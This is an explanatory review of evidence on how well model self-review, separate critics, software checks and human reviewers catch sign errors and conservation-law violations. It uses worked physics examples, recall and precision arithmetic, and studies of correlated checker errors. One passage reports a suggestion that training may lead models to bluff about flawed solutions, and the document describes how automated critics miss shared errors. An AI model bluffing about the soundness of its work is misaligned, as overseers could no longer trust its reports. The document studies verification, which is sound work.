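# Self-reflection and external verification of model outputs: the evidence on catching sign errors and conservation-law violations

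## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write out long calculations in physics and mathematics. A single error can ruin the result, so users need a way to check it. They can ask the model to review its own work, give the work to a second model, test it with software, or read it line by line. Writers call these practices self-reflection, self-correction or verification, but use the terms inconsistently. Many experiments have measured whether such checks make models' answers more accurate overall, which is a broader question than whether they catch a particular kind of error.

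In *Can Theoretical Physics Research Benefit from Language Agents?* (2025, revised March 2026), Lu and co-authors write that self-reflection, by external modules or through human oversight, has brought promising gains on scientific tasks. They say it is especially useful for catching logical inconsistencies, sign errors in derivations and violations of conservation laws. The machine-learning conference ICML lists the paper under a new title, *Position: LLM for Physics Research Requires Domain-Specialized Training and Tooling*.

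As the new title suggests, the paper argues a position, and Lu and co-authors report no experiment of their own on this point. They cite earlier studies for the general gains but cite nothing for the sentence about sign errors and conservation laws. An optimistic reading of that sentence is also in slight tension with their main thesis, which is that prompting alone cannot close the gaps in models' physical reasoning and that physics needs specially trained models with verification tools built for the subject.

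### Wrong signs and broken conservation laws

A derivation is a chain of steps that leads from stated assumptions to a formula or number. For example, suppose a ball is thrown straight up at speed v₀, with upward as positive. Gravity slows it, so its velocity after time t is v = v₀ − gt, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Adding up the velocity over time gives the height, h = v₀t − ½gt². The ball stops rising when v reaches zero, at t = v₀/g, and substituting that time into the height formula gives a peak height of v₀²/2g.

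A sign error is a plus written for a minus, or the reverse, with the magnitudes right at that step. If the first formula has a plus instead of a minus, the height becomes v₀t + ½gt² even if every later step is correct. The velocity then reaches zero at t = −v₀/g, before the throw, and the "peak" is at −v₀²/2g, below the thrower's hand. The error is easy to notice here because the answer is absurd. In a longer calculation, the flipped term combines with other terms, including some it should have cancelled. The final number then has the wrong size too, and nothing in it shows where the error occurred. Two sign errors can also cancel each other, so a faulty derivation can end in a correct answer.

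*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by one of its models, and that three of them had to be taken down within days because of a sign error.

A conservation law is a rule that some total, such as energy, momentum or electric charge, stays the same in an isolated system. The ball's total energy is its energy of motion plus its energy of height, ½mv² + mgh, where m is its mass. With the correct formulas, this sum stays at its starting value of ½mv₀² throughout the flight, but with the flipped sign it grows forever. Physicists put great trust in conservation laws because they follow from symmetries. Momentum is conserved, for example, because the laws of nature are the same everywhere.

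Sign errors and conservation-law violations overlap, but either can occur without the other. If the ball's starting velocity has the wrong sign, the formulas describe a ball thrown at the ground, but energy still balances. Leaving the ½ out of the height formula breaks the energy balance even though every sign is right. Evidence that a checker is good at finding one kind of error is therefore weak evidence that it is good at finding the other.

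### Four things that go by the name of reflection

"Self-reflection" by an outside module or a person is already a stretched use of the word. It covers at least four activities.

In self-critique, the solver (the model that wrote the derivation) reviews its own answer without new information. A separate critic is another model, or another call to the same model with its own instructions and context (the text the model is given). A mechanical check is a test that software runs: symbolic algebra, a numerical comparison, or a proof checker that accepts only steps allowed by fixed rules. The last option is a human reviewer, who may know things about the problem that are not in the prompt.

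A critic's separation from the solver affects how much it helps. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025), by a different group from the physics paper's, tested 37 models on nine sets of problems, from sudoku to competition mathematics. Models judged their own solutions, solutions from relatives in the same model family, and solutions from other families. They gained least from judging themselves and most from judging other families, and the benefit shrank as solver and verifier grew more alike. None of the problem sets consisted of physics derivations, and the study measured whether the answer was right.

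Mechanical checks don't need a second model. *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) describes a system that picks out mathematical identities while the model is still writing and tests them on an ordinary processor. But such software tests only what someone has set it up to test, and it can mislead. Lu and co-authors warn of simulations that appear to conserve energy only because of numerical artifacts.

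### Noticing, locating and repairing

Saying that a check "caught" an error can mean that it detected a wrong answer, located the faulty step, or repaired the error. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) defines these as separate tasks. Detecting means saying whether a given solution is wrong. Locating means naming the step where the first error occurs. Repairing means producing a new solution whose final answer agrees with the reference solution, which the graders take as correct.

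Li tested older models on 500 of the harder problems in a set of grade-school word problems. GPT-3.5 recognized 137 of its 168 wrong solutions as wrong, but when asked to check and fix them, it corrected only 45. Claude 3 Haiku recognized only 15 of its 148 wrong solutions but corrected 43. A model can evidently reach the right answer by solving the problem again, without spotting the mistake.

Li also gave each model a hint about where the error was, using the model's own guess at the location. Correction rates fell for GPT-3.5 and Claude. The third model, from DeepSeek, went from 5 corrections in 30 to 8, although Li writes that the hints hurt every model. These models are outdated and school arithmetic is very different from field theory, so the exact rates matter less than the finding that the abilities did not go together. Li also tested whether models noticed errors only on wrong solutions,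 so a model that called every solution wrong would have earned a perfect score.

*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) makes the same three-way split and reports an improvement of 15 to 31 percent from self-correction. In that experiment, an oracle, a judge that is always correct about whether an answer is right, signaled when the model should go back. The model did not have to notice errors itself, so the figure measures only how well it could locate and repair them.

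Errors often go unrepaired even after they are detected. In the experiments of *Catch It Where It Happens*, between 21 and 51 percent of the wrong answers in which the software detected a violation became correct after it intervened. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that better detection of faults in a model's arithmetic brought no significant gain in accuracy. It recommends judging a checker by how often the action that follows a flag repairs a wrong answer and how often it damages a right one. That seems the correct standard for an automatic system, but a physicist reading the output can still benefit from a flag on the right line, even if the model cannot fix the error.

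### Recall, false alarms and precision

Three terms describe how well a checker detects errors. Recall is the share of errors that it flags. Precision is the share of its flags that point to real errors. A false alarm is a flag on something correct.

A small test in *AI CFD Scientist* (2026) shows why all three are necessary. The paper's system simulates fluid flow and uses a model to inspect the resulting figures. In the test, this model inspected 16 cases with planted faults and 4 clean ones. It flagged 14 of the 16 faulty cases, for a recall of 87.5 percent. It also flagged all 4 clean cases, so 14 of its 18 flags were correct, for a precision of 78 percent.

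Both percentages are less impressive than they look, because a checker that flagged every case would have had a recall of 100 percent and a precision of 80 percent. The system's precision was high only because faulty cases outnumbered clean ones four to one. With 4 faulty cases and 16 clean ones, the same detection and false-alarm rates would give a precision of about 18 percent. Most lines in a competent derivation are correct, so a checker that goes through one line by line faces something much more like the second mixture. The paper attributes the false alarms to the incomplete set of figures that came with the clean cases.

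Checkers also trade one measure against another. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) compares four of them on models' claims about molecular formulas:

| Checker | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Software that compares the claim with a reference value | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| Language model as judge, without tools | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| Agreement among repeated answers | 0.85 | 0.40 |
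| Spread of meanings among repeated answers | 0.93 | 0.31 |

The judge missed more than a quarter of the errors, but most of its flags were correct. The software missed few errors, but about half of its flags were false alarms, so a mechanical check can be imprecise. Only the software could also supply the correct value needed to repair an error.

Measuring precision accurately requires a complete list of the real errors. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025), a test of whether models can find known errors in scientific papers, counts a flag as right only if it matches an error already on the list, so a model loses precision when it flags a real error that nobody had recorded. The paper therefore advises readers who doubt that the list is complete to look at recall. Lu, Teehan and colleagues use "precision" differently. They count acceptance of a solution as the positive result, so their precision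 is the share of accepted solutions that are correct and does not directly measure how many flags are right.

Someone has to check whether a critic's objections are valid. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), an account of using AI agents for research in economic theory, describes a critic that raised false alarms over mismatched conventions and demanded needless generality, which a person had to weed out. Sign checks can produce the same kind of false alarm. If downward is positive, the ball's velocity correctly contains +gt, but a critic that assumes upward is positive will flag it. The paper also stresses that when a critic reports no errors, it means only that the attempts made so far found none.

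### What a critic should see

Lu and co-authors suggest that several agents could share the checking, each responsible for a different physical constraint, such as dimensional consistency (whether the units in an equation agree) or symmetry. Builders of such a system must decide how much of the solver's work a critic can read. Several builders of mathematics agents hide the intermediate work from the critic.

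A critic that reads the solver's reasoning may follow it into the same mistake. In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) give some support for this concern from Aletheia, Google DeepMind's mathematics agent. They observed that a model could recognize flaws it had overlooked once they separated its final output from its earlier "thinking" text and gave it suitable instructions. They suggest that training may encourage models to bluff, or that a long train of thought makes a wrong solution look better supported than it is. Aletheia scored 95 percent on a set of olympiad-level proof problems and beat the same underlying model working without the agent's structure, but this comparison of whole systems doesn't isolate the effect of hiding the reasoning. Measuring that effect requires an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system and measures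 the difference.

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, come closer to isolating the effect. They asked 11 models to solve problems with and without a wrong draft in the context, and the draft typically lowered performance by 10 to 20 percent. Telling the models that the draft was wrong did not eliminate the drop, and on an arithmetic puzzle their new attempts remained structurally similar to the wrong draft. On one small set of hard competition problems, a weaker model, GPT-OSS-20B, fell from 52 percent to 18 percent, while GPT-5 barely changed. Because the models had to produce a new solution, the result is more relevant to repairing errors than to noticing them.

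Designers must also choose how much of the original work to hide from the critic. A critic that sees only the final formula can compare it with an independent calculation, but it cannot point to the faulty line. Rethlas, a proving system that Liu describes, handles this sensibly. Its verifier starts afresh with each submission and reads the full written proof and its references, but none of the exploration that led to the proof. *QED* (2026), another proving system, separates prover and verifier because a shared context had produced circular reasoning. However, *Theorist Toolbox* warns that an error will go undetected if both models treat the same false lemma as true.

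### What an experiment counts

A system can do well on a test that measures neither sign errors nor conservation-law violations. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026) tests 39 models on quantum field theory, the theory behind particle physics. Software compares each final answer with the reference, and a language model judges the cases that the software cannot confirm. Each answer is marked only right or wrong, so a flipped sign, a missing factor of two and a misread question all count the same, and two sign errors that cancel do not lower the score.

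*DualityCert* (2026), by contrast, plants known faults in 145 claims that two different quantum field theories describe the same physics. One of its four kinds of fault is a flipped coefficient sign, so a separate count for that kind would bear directly on sign errors, at least planted ones, but a count that pooled all four kinds would not. The test for each result offered in support of the claim by Lu and co-authors is therefore whether it measures wrong signs and broken conservation laws or only whether the final answer was right.

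## What each kind of check can detect

A critic that tests only energy will miss every error that leaves the energy unchanged, however capable the critic is. We can therefore work out part of what review can achieve from the checks themselves, using a few small examples. The numbers below are illustrations, except for those credited to named studies. Finding out how often models make such errors requires measurement.

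### A collision with three candidate answers

A 1 kg ball moving right at 3 m/s hits a 2 kg ball at rest. The collision is elastic, so the total kinetic energy is the same before and after. With right as positive, the lighter ball rebounds at −1 m/s and the heavier ball moves off at +2 m/s.

Momentum is mass times velocity, so the total before the collision is 1 × 3 = 3 kg·m/s. Afterwards it is 1 × (−1) + 2 × 2 = 3 kg·m/s. The total kinetic energy, ½mv² added up for both balls, is 4.5 joules (J) before and after.

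Suppose the solver loses the minus sign and answers +1 and +2. The units are still right. The energy is also right, because squaring a velocity removes its sign. But the momentum is now 1 + 4 = 5 instead of 3. A momentum check catches any single flipped velocity in this problem, because changing v to −v shifts the total by 2mv.

The answer 3 and 0 has the right momentum and energy, since these are the velocities the balls started with, but it is wrong because the light ball would have to pass through the heavy one. A solver can easily arrive at this answer because the two conservation laws together lead to a quadratic equation with two solutions. In a worked collision from MIT OpenCourseWare, they are minus one third of the initial velocity and the initial velocity itself, which here means −1 and 3. The Physics Hypertextbook's *Momentum and Energy* explains that the unwanted solution describes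 objects that never collided. Only the plus-or-minus sign in the quadratic formula separates the two solutions, so picking the wrong one is a kind of sign error that neither conservation law can detect.

The order of the balls does rule it out, because the heavy ball must end up in front, moving right faster than the light one. The answer +1 and +2 passes that test but fails a momentum check. An energy check catches neither wrong answer.

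### An integral checked in reverse

Differentiation undoes integration, so differentiating the result of an integral should give back the original expression. For example, integrating x sin x by parts gives −x cos x − ∫(−cos x) dx, which simplifies to −x cos x + sin x plus a constant. The remaining integral has one minus sign in front of it and another inside it, and it is easy to lose one.

Suppose the solver integrates x sin x and writes −x cos x − sin x. Differentiating this gives x sin x − 2 cos x, which doesn't match the integrand. The extra −2 cos x is twice the derivative of −sin x, which points to −sin x as the faulty term.

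A numerical check can miss the same error. Between 0 and π, the correct and faulty formulas both give an area of π, because sin x is zero at both ends. Between 0 and π/2, they give 1 and −1 respectively. A numerical test should therefore use several values and avoid those where terms vanish.

Differentiating the answer checks it only against the integral as written. If an earlier step produced x sin x when it should have produced −x sin x, the check will pass but the result will have the wrong sign. The check can also pass when the working is faulty. A solver might drop a minus sign to get −x cos x − ∫cos x dx, then wrongly take the integral of cos x to be −sin x. The two errors cancel, so the final formula is correct, and only reading the individual steps will reveal them. The false rule about cos x may cause a wrong answer the next time the solver uses it.

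### What six common checks expose

The table covers six checks, including four that Lu and colleagues discuss in their position paper on physics. They note that models have some ability to work out a special case when asked, but are still poor at choosing a useful one unprompted.

| Check | What it can expose | What it cannot expose | When it flags a correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | A missing or extra physical quantity | Flipped signs; wrong factors such as ½ or 4π | The derivation sets a constant, such as the speed of light, to 1 |
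| Limiting and special cases | A wrong sign or factor in a term that matters in the chosen case | Errors in terms that vanish in that case | The checker expects the wrong behavior |
| Symmetry | A result that changes when it should stay the same, or the reverse | Errors that respect the symmetry | Something in the problem, such as a slope, breaks the symmetry |
| Conservation | Errors that change the total | Errors that leave the total alone, such as a flipped velocity in an energy check | The system is open, or the quantity can turn into something else |
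| Substitution back | Most errors made in solving the equation as written | A wrong equation; a root that makes no physical sense; errors that cancel | The checker fails to recognize two forms of the same expression |
| Recomputation by another route | Slips made on only one route | A misreading or assumption that both routes share | The error is in the new route, or the routes use different conventions |

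A units check is the weakest of these checks for catching wrong signs. Hofmann, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Sensemaking of physics equations*, point out that it cannot detect errors in factors without units, such as 4π. A minus sign is also such a factor, since it multiplies a term by −1. The check is still useful for other errors. Wilcox and Corsiglia (2019), in *A cross-context look at upper-division student difficulties with integration*, examined 329 exam solutions by physics students. A units check would have exposed an error in 78 of them, and a check of limits would have exposed one in 62. How often a units check helps depends heavily on the question. In *Analytic Framework for Students' Use of Mathematics in Upper-Division Physics* (2013), it would have helped 10 percent of students on one part of an exam problem and 33 percent on another.

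Checking a limiting case can catch a sign error only if the term with the wrong sign doesn't vanish in that case. For a block sliding down a slope, Hofmann and colleagues give the acceleration as g(sin α − μ cos α), where α is the angle of the slope and μ is the coefficient of friction. They suggest checking a vertical slope and a slope without friction. The friction term is zero in both cases, so a formula with plus instead of minus would pass. Flat ground would expose the error, because the wrong formula would then have friction speeding the block up.

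The checker also needs to know what should happen in the limit. Three pairs of students whom Wilcox and Corsiglia interviewed wrongly ruled out a proposed answer because they expected the formulas to become infinite at zero distance. A wrong formula can also pass the check. On an exam question about a formula's behavior at large distances, 55 students tried to show that their formula had the expected form, and 14 of them had made earlier mistakes that happened to produce exactly that form.

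Symmetry can help the energy check catch the wrong answer +1 and +2 in the collision. The laws of motion are the same for someone walking to the right at 1 m/s, who measures every velocity as 1 m/s lower. For this observer, the balls have 3 J before the collision, but the answer +1 and +2 becomes 0 and +1, which gives only 1 J. Energy must balance for both observers, so the answer must be wrong. The answer 3 and 0 also passes this test. The walking observer should see the velocities change from 2 and −1 to −2 and +1. Reversing both signs in that result gives 2 and −1 again, so the answer 3 and 0 is equivalent to a pair of sign errors that leave total momentum and energy unchanged.

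A critic that assumes the wrong sign convention will flag correct work, as with the thrown ball. A momentum check avoids this error. With left as positive, the light ball's final velocity is +1 and the heavy ball's is −2, and the total momentum is −3 before and after. Even +1 and +2 would be correct if the answer listed speeds, which have no direction. A critic must therefore know what the symbols mean before it can judge a sign, and Lu and colleagues warn that models may try to change notation that was already correct.

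Conservation checks raise false alarms when something outside the system acts on it. *Elastic Collisions in One Dimension*, in College Physics 2e, states that momentum is conserved whenever the net external force is zero. If the light ball bounces off a fixed wall, its momentum correctly changes from 3 to −3 because the wall pushes on it. A critic that required the momentum to stay at 3 would reject this correct answer in favor of one where the ball passes through the wall. A better check is whether the change, −6, matches the impulse from the wall, which also tests the sign.

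Kinetic energy can change even without an outside force. If the two balls stick together, they move off at 1 m/s. Momentum is still 3 kg·m/s, but kinetic energy drops from 4.5 J to 1.5 J, and the other 3 J becomes heat. The Physics Hypertextbook calls conservation of kinetic energy "not a law, just a statement of a possibility".

### When review raises accuracy

False alarms matter because a system that acts on them can ruin correct work. Suppose a solver gets a share e of its answers wrong. A critic reviews every answer, and the solver revises the ones that the critic flags. The critic flags a share r of the wrong answers (its recall), and revision repairs a share c of those, so repairs add e·r·c to accuracy. The critic also flags a share f of the right answers, and revision spoils a share b of those, which costs (1 − e)·f·b. The change in accuracy is therefore

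e·r·c − (1 − e)·f·b

Let r, c and b all be 0.5 and let f be 0.1. The table applies this critic to a weak solver and a strong one, each with 2,000 answers.

| | Weak solver (e = 0.4) | Strong solver (e = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers at the start | 800 | 100 |
| Wrong answers flagged | 400 | 50 |
| Wrong answers repaired | 200 | 25 |
| Right answers at the start | 1,200 | 1,900 |
| Right answers flagged | 120 | 190 |
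| Right answers spoiled | 60 | 95 |
| Change in accuracy | +7 points | −3.5 points |

The critic is equally good in both columns. It lowers the strong solver's accuracy because that solver has few errors to fix and many correct answers that the critic can make wrong. At these rates, review leaves accuracy unchanged when one answer in six is wrong.

Repeating the review doesn't solve this problem. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) shows that if the rates stay the same from round to round, accuracy settles at a level that depends only on those rates. Here that level is 83 percent, the break-even point. With repeated review, the weak solver's accuracy would rise towards it from 60 percent, and the strong solver's would fall towards it from 95 percent.

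The formula only counts right and wrong answers, so it holds for any set of answers graded before and after review. An early version of the split, in *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024), was between keeping right answers and fixing wrong ones. Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, use the same four rates as above. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, combines flagging and revision into one rate for repairs and one for damage, and works out how the requirement grows with the solver's accuracy. The repair rate must be more than 3 times the damage rate for a solver that is right 75 percent of the time, and more than 19 times for one that is right 95 percent of the time.

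Predicting how review will affect a different solver is harder because the rates change from solver to solver. In Li's school-arithmetic tests, the most accurate of the three models (94 percent) repaired the smallest share of its errors. One plausible reason is that a strong solver's remaining errors are the difficult ones. Review would then help strong solvers even less than the formula suggests when c stays fixed.

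Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, tested critics on 100 olympiad problems, of which the solver got 52 right. When the solver's own model acted as critic, it flagged 41 of the 48 wrong answers and 18 of the 52 right ones. Revision then corrected 9 wrong answers and made 3 right ones wrong, a gain of 6 percentage points that could easily be chance. A critic from another model family flagged 27 wrong answers and 1 right one, but revision then corrected 12 wrong answers and made no right ones wrong.

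Self-review did little damage only because the solver kept its original answer after 15 of the 18 false alarms. It changed the other three answers from right to wrong. If the self-review rates carried over to a solver that was right 95 percent of the time, accuracy would fall by about 4.5 points.

*MatSciBench* (2025), a set of materials-science questions, shows a similar pattern across five models. Self-correction improved 233 answers and worsened 342. Accuracy fell by 2.6 percent on easy questions but by only 1.1 percent on hard ones, where there were fewer right answers to change to wrong ones.

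Measured repair rates can also be misleading. If the grading software cannot read a first answer but can read the revised one, it records a repair even though the reasoning may not have changed. Chen and colleagues looked at 12 combinations of model and task in which a meaningful share of answers was unreadable, and found that these formatting effects were larger than the changes in content.

### Why most flags can be false when errors are rare

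A critic's precision, the share of its flags that point to real errors, falls as errors become rarer. Suppose that 2 percent of the claims in some derivations are wrong, and that a critic flags 80 percent of the wrong claims and 5 percent of the correct ones. Out of 1,000 claims, it flags 16 of the 20 wrong ones and 49 of the 980 correct ones. Only 16 of its 65 flags, about a quarter, point to real errors.

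Better recall would barely improve precision. A critic that found all 20 errors would still have a precision of 29 percent, whereas halving the false-alarm rate would raise it to about 40 percent. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) makes the same point about models that screen online content. When one item in a thousand breaks the rules, a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent makes about half of all flags false.

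*HALLMARK* (2026), which tests how well models detect bad citations, calculates that if 2 percent of entries were bad, about 24 of every 25 flags from GPT-5.1 would be false alarms. If 1 to 2 percent were bad, even the best tool would raise four or five false alarms for each bad citation it caught.

Long derivations make the problem worse. If the critic above checks each line separately and its false alarms are independent, a fully correct 50-line derivation has a 92 percent chance of being flagged at least once. The flags may still help a physicist who can dismiss a false one in a minute, but they are a poor basis for automatically rejecting whole derivations.

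### Two checkers with the same blind spot

A second critic helps only if it catches errors that the first one misses. If each critic misses 20 percent of errors, the pair will miss 4 percent when their misses are independent, but still 20 percent when they miss exactly the same errors. In that second case, adding the critic can also lower precision, because its false alarms may fall on different claims. In the example with 1,000 claims, independent false alarms would lower precision from 25 to about 14 percent if the second critic found no additional errors.

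Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. If two checkers accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If one checker misses 10 percent of errors and another misses 5 percent, together they miss 0.5 percent when their misses are independent. This can rise to 5 percent if their misses overlap completely, in which case the weaker checker adds nothing. The average correlation for the models' written verdicts was 0.25. At that level, the two checkers in this example would together miss about 2.1 percent of errors, four times the figure for independent misses.

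In the collision, two critics that both test energy will accept +1 and +2, even if the critics were built by different companies. Replacing one with a critic that tests momentum would catch that error, though both would still accept 3 and 0. Asking the same critic again helps less. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* that extra sampling can reduce random variation while leaving a shared systematic error unchanged. A minus sign dropped in copying may not recur on a second attempt, but a misread sign convention probably will.

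Different models share many errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when two models both answered a question wrong on one multiple-choice set, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. Random choice would give 33 percent. More accurate models agreed more often when wrong, even when they came from different companies. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine model judges provided about as much information as two independent judges. On 5 percent of the items, all nine were wrong.

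The benefit of choosing a critic from another model family is less clear. Lu, Teehan and colleagues found that models gained most from judging other families' solutions, and Tanveer's results suggest the same. Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors but hardly changed the share of false claims that both models accepted. Their models judged fixed statements instead of each other's work, which may explain part of the difference.

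They also describe a way to find some shared errors without an answer key, by asking a checker about both a claim and its opposite. A checker that accepts both "the light ball ends up moving left" and "the light ball ends up moving right" has made a mistake. But a checker with the wrong sign convention swaps left and right consistently, so it never contradicts itself and this method misses the error.

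Software engineers once hoped that separately written versions of a program would fail independently. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson in which the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Later work by Hatton suggested that using several versions could still make a system usefully more reliable, so overlapping failures reduce the value of a second check but don't always eliminate it.

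*Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (Rovai, 2026) describes a project comparing two satellite catalogues that computed seven totals by two routes, each using different software. The routes agreed on all seven totals, but three were wrong, including one reported as 932 that should have been 220. For that total, both routes relied on the same misreading of the catalogue's status codes, which treated a docked spacecraft as still in orbit. Rovai then asked models to write an independent check of the total. Of 75 attempts, 72 reproduced the error, including 29 of the 30 in which the prompt contained the catalogue's definitions of the codes.

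## How often models make these errors and where a wrong sign arises

Few studies count sign errors separately, and the clearest count comes from linear algebra rather than physics. In *LinAlg-Bench*, Agarwal, Rajbhar and Tariq (2026) gave each of ten language models 660 problems about 3×3, 4×4 and 5×5 matrices (grids of numbers). The models could not use tools, and the researchers graded all 6,600 answers against exact solutions from symbolic algebra software.

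Many of the problems required calculating a determinant, a single number derived from the whole matrix. For a 2×2 matrix with a and b in the top row and c and d below, it is ad − bc. For a larger matrix, a common method multiplies each entry in the top row by the determinant of the smaller matrix left after deleting that entry's row and column. It then alternately adds and subtracts the results, starting with addition. Written out in full, a 4×4 determinant has 24 products, half of them with a minus sign, and a 5×5 determinant has 120.

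The models got 1,156 answers wrong. For each one, a set of language-model judges found the first wrong step and classified the error, using the same definition of a sign error as above. The judges' labels matched the researchers' on 92.6 percent of 593 answers.

| Matrix size | Wrong answers out of 2,200 | Sign errors | Sign errors as a share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 100 | 33 | 33% |
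| 4×4 | 394 | 123 | 31% |
| 5×5 | 662 | 114 | 17% |

Sign errors were the most common failure when models still carried out the method. Their share fell at 5×5 because models increasingly abandoned the method and invented an answer, which accounted for 47 percent of failures at that size.

The rate of sign errors also varied widely between models. The four weakest made 221 of the 270 errors, averaging about one in every 12 answers. The other six averaged about one in every 80, and one of them, a Gemini Pro model, made none.

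A matrix has a set of characteristic numbers, called eigenvalues, that must add up to the sum of the entries on its diagonal. Checking this total is much like checking that energy is conserved. In a sample of 20 invented sets of eigenvalues, 9 had the right total, so a checker that tested only the total would have accepted them.

### One wrong token

The same three researchers then looked inside models to see where a wrong sign comes from. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar, 2026) opens with a 4×4 determinant that the model Qwen 2.5 gave as 323 when the answer is 83. The model got every product and sum right but wrote a minus where the method requires a plus. That sign was a single token, the unit of text that a language model writes at each step, and it was the only mistake. Flipping a sign shifts a sum by twice the affected term, so the gap of 240 means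 that a term of size 120 had the wrong sign.

Looking inside a model requires access to its weights, so the study used five open models, all well behind the current best: Gemma 3, Mistral Small, Phi-4, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5. The models solved problems on 4×4 determinants and integration by parts, the method behind the x sin x example above. Of the 3,253 cases collected, 1,528 contained a sign error and the rest were correct solutions for comparison. Error rates differed greatly between models. Collecting a little over 200 determinant errors per model took 4,050 problems for Gemma but only 675 for Qwen.

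A language model passes its input through a stack of layers (80 in Llama). Each layer adds to an internal state, a long list of numbers, and the final state determines the next token. The researchers replayed each solution up to the sign and calculated, after every layer, which sign the model would write if it stopped there.

Models usually settled on the sign late in the network. In 70 to 100 percent of the errors clear enough to measure, depending on the model and task, the wrong sign's lead peaked in the last quarter of the network. Only 26 of these 703 errors were truly settled early. Neither sign usually had a clear lead halfway through the network, although the wrong sign should already have been ahead if the model had merely been carrying forward an earlier mistake. Correct signs also mostly emerged late, so the timing does not distinguish errors from correct work.

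The late layers did different jobs in different models:

- A "stamp" layer pushes toward minus regardless of which sign is right.
- An "amplifier" layer strengthens whichever sign is already ahead.
- A "rescue" layer pushes back against a stamp.

In Qwen, two layers push the output toward a minus sign, and a layer between them pushes back toward plus. When the correct sign is plus, Qwen tends to make an error if the middle layer pushes back too weakly. Llama's last layer amplifies the signal it receives from earlier layers.

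The researchers found no layer among those responsible that always pushes toward plus. Consistent with this, the models wrote a wrong minus about twice as often as a wrong plus (1,037 cases against 491). Models may learn to favor minus because mathematical writing puts a sign on negative numbers but not on positive ones. Qwen's push toward minus was already present before its chat training, which is consistent with this explanation, but nobody has yet checked the explanation against the training text.

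### Removing the minus sign

The researchers next tried to change the sign by finding a direction in the internal state that corresponds to writing a minus and subtracting it at the responsible layers. In Llama, this turned a wrong minus into a plus in 13 of 14 integration errors that they had not used to find the direction. The edit worked less often in Gemma, Mistral and Qwen, with success rates between 24 and 70 percent. Random edits of the same size flipped 1 sign in 923 attempts.

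The edit can't be used to correct errors because it also removes correct minus signs. In Llama's determinants, it made 131 of 138 correct minus signs wrong and left all 72 correct plus signs unchanged. The direction represents "minus", and the researchers found nothing in it that separates a wrong minus from a right one. Copying internal states from correct solutions into faulty ones also repaired almost nothing. The study therefore offers no internal signal that a checker could use to detect sign errors. The researchers scored only the sign, because strongly edited models often failed to finish a solution with a readable answer.

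The edit almost never worked on Phi-4. It flipped only 6 of 173 wrong minus signs in determinants and 4 of 108 in integrals, even though Phi-4 settles its signs as late as the other models do. About 15 layers contribute to the sign in Phi-4, and the wrong sign's median lead in determinants corresponds to odds of roughly 50 million to one. Agarwal and colleagues had predicted before the final test that this model would be the hardest to change.

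Given those odds, self-review that looks for signs of hesitation would miss such an error, and resampling the token after the same text would almost never produce the other sign. A reviewer would have to recompute the sign from the matrix. The study did not test whether the models could do that when they reread their own work.

### What physics error counts include

Counts of errors in physics use broader categories. Woodward, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters and used a larger one to classify the errors in its failed attempts. The table shows how training on another model's successful solutions changed the average number of major errors per failed attempt, for the 20 problems that improved most.

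| Category | What it covers | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | Misremembered physics, misread problems, contradictions of earlier results | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Mathematical | Algebra mistakes, wrong signs, missing factors | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| Logical | Invalid deductions, unjustified assumptions | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Executional | Mistakes in turning a formula into code | 0.19 | 0.29 |

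By these figures, mathematical errors made up about 27 percent of major errors before training and 32 percent afterwards. Their number did not increase, since failed attempts fell from 1,499 to 493. Their share rose because the other common problem, faulty knowledge of physics, declined faster.

We cannot tell how many of the mathematical errors were wrong signs, because software merged any "sign error" labels from the classifying model into the mathematical category. Some wrong signs were also counted as factual or logical errors. In one factual error, the model misremembered the square of a standard matrix as minus the identity matrix instead of plus. In one logical error, it derived that a quantity grows as z² and then concluded that it scales as z⁻². Woodward and colleagues had tried finer categories, but the labels changed from one run to the next, and human experts often found both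 versions reasonable.

None of these counts has a category for broken conservation laws. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain*, the test of 39 models on quantum field theory, sorts wrong answers into conceptual errors, calculation errors, failures to follow instructions, and "strong-prior" errors, where a model gives a familiar textbook result instead of the one the question requires. *PRL-Bench* (2026), a test based on physics research, separates conceptual, derivation and calculation errors from incomplete answers. A broken energy balance could fall under several of these headings, depending on whether the model chose the wrong formula or lost a factor of two. These studies therefore don't estimate how often model derivations violate conservation laws, which makes it hard to say how much a conservation check would help.

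### How much is left to catch at the frontier

The strongest models now make few errors on problems with a definite answer. In the quantum field theory test, twelve models scored above 95 percent, and GPT-6.1 Sol solved all 75 problems. Weaker models made mostly conceptual errors. These were uncommon among the strongest models, which still sometimes miscalculated or answered a different question from the one asked.

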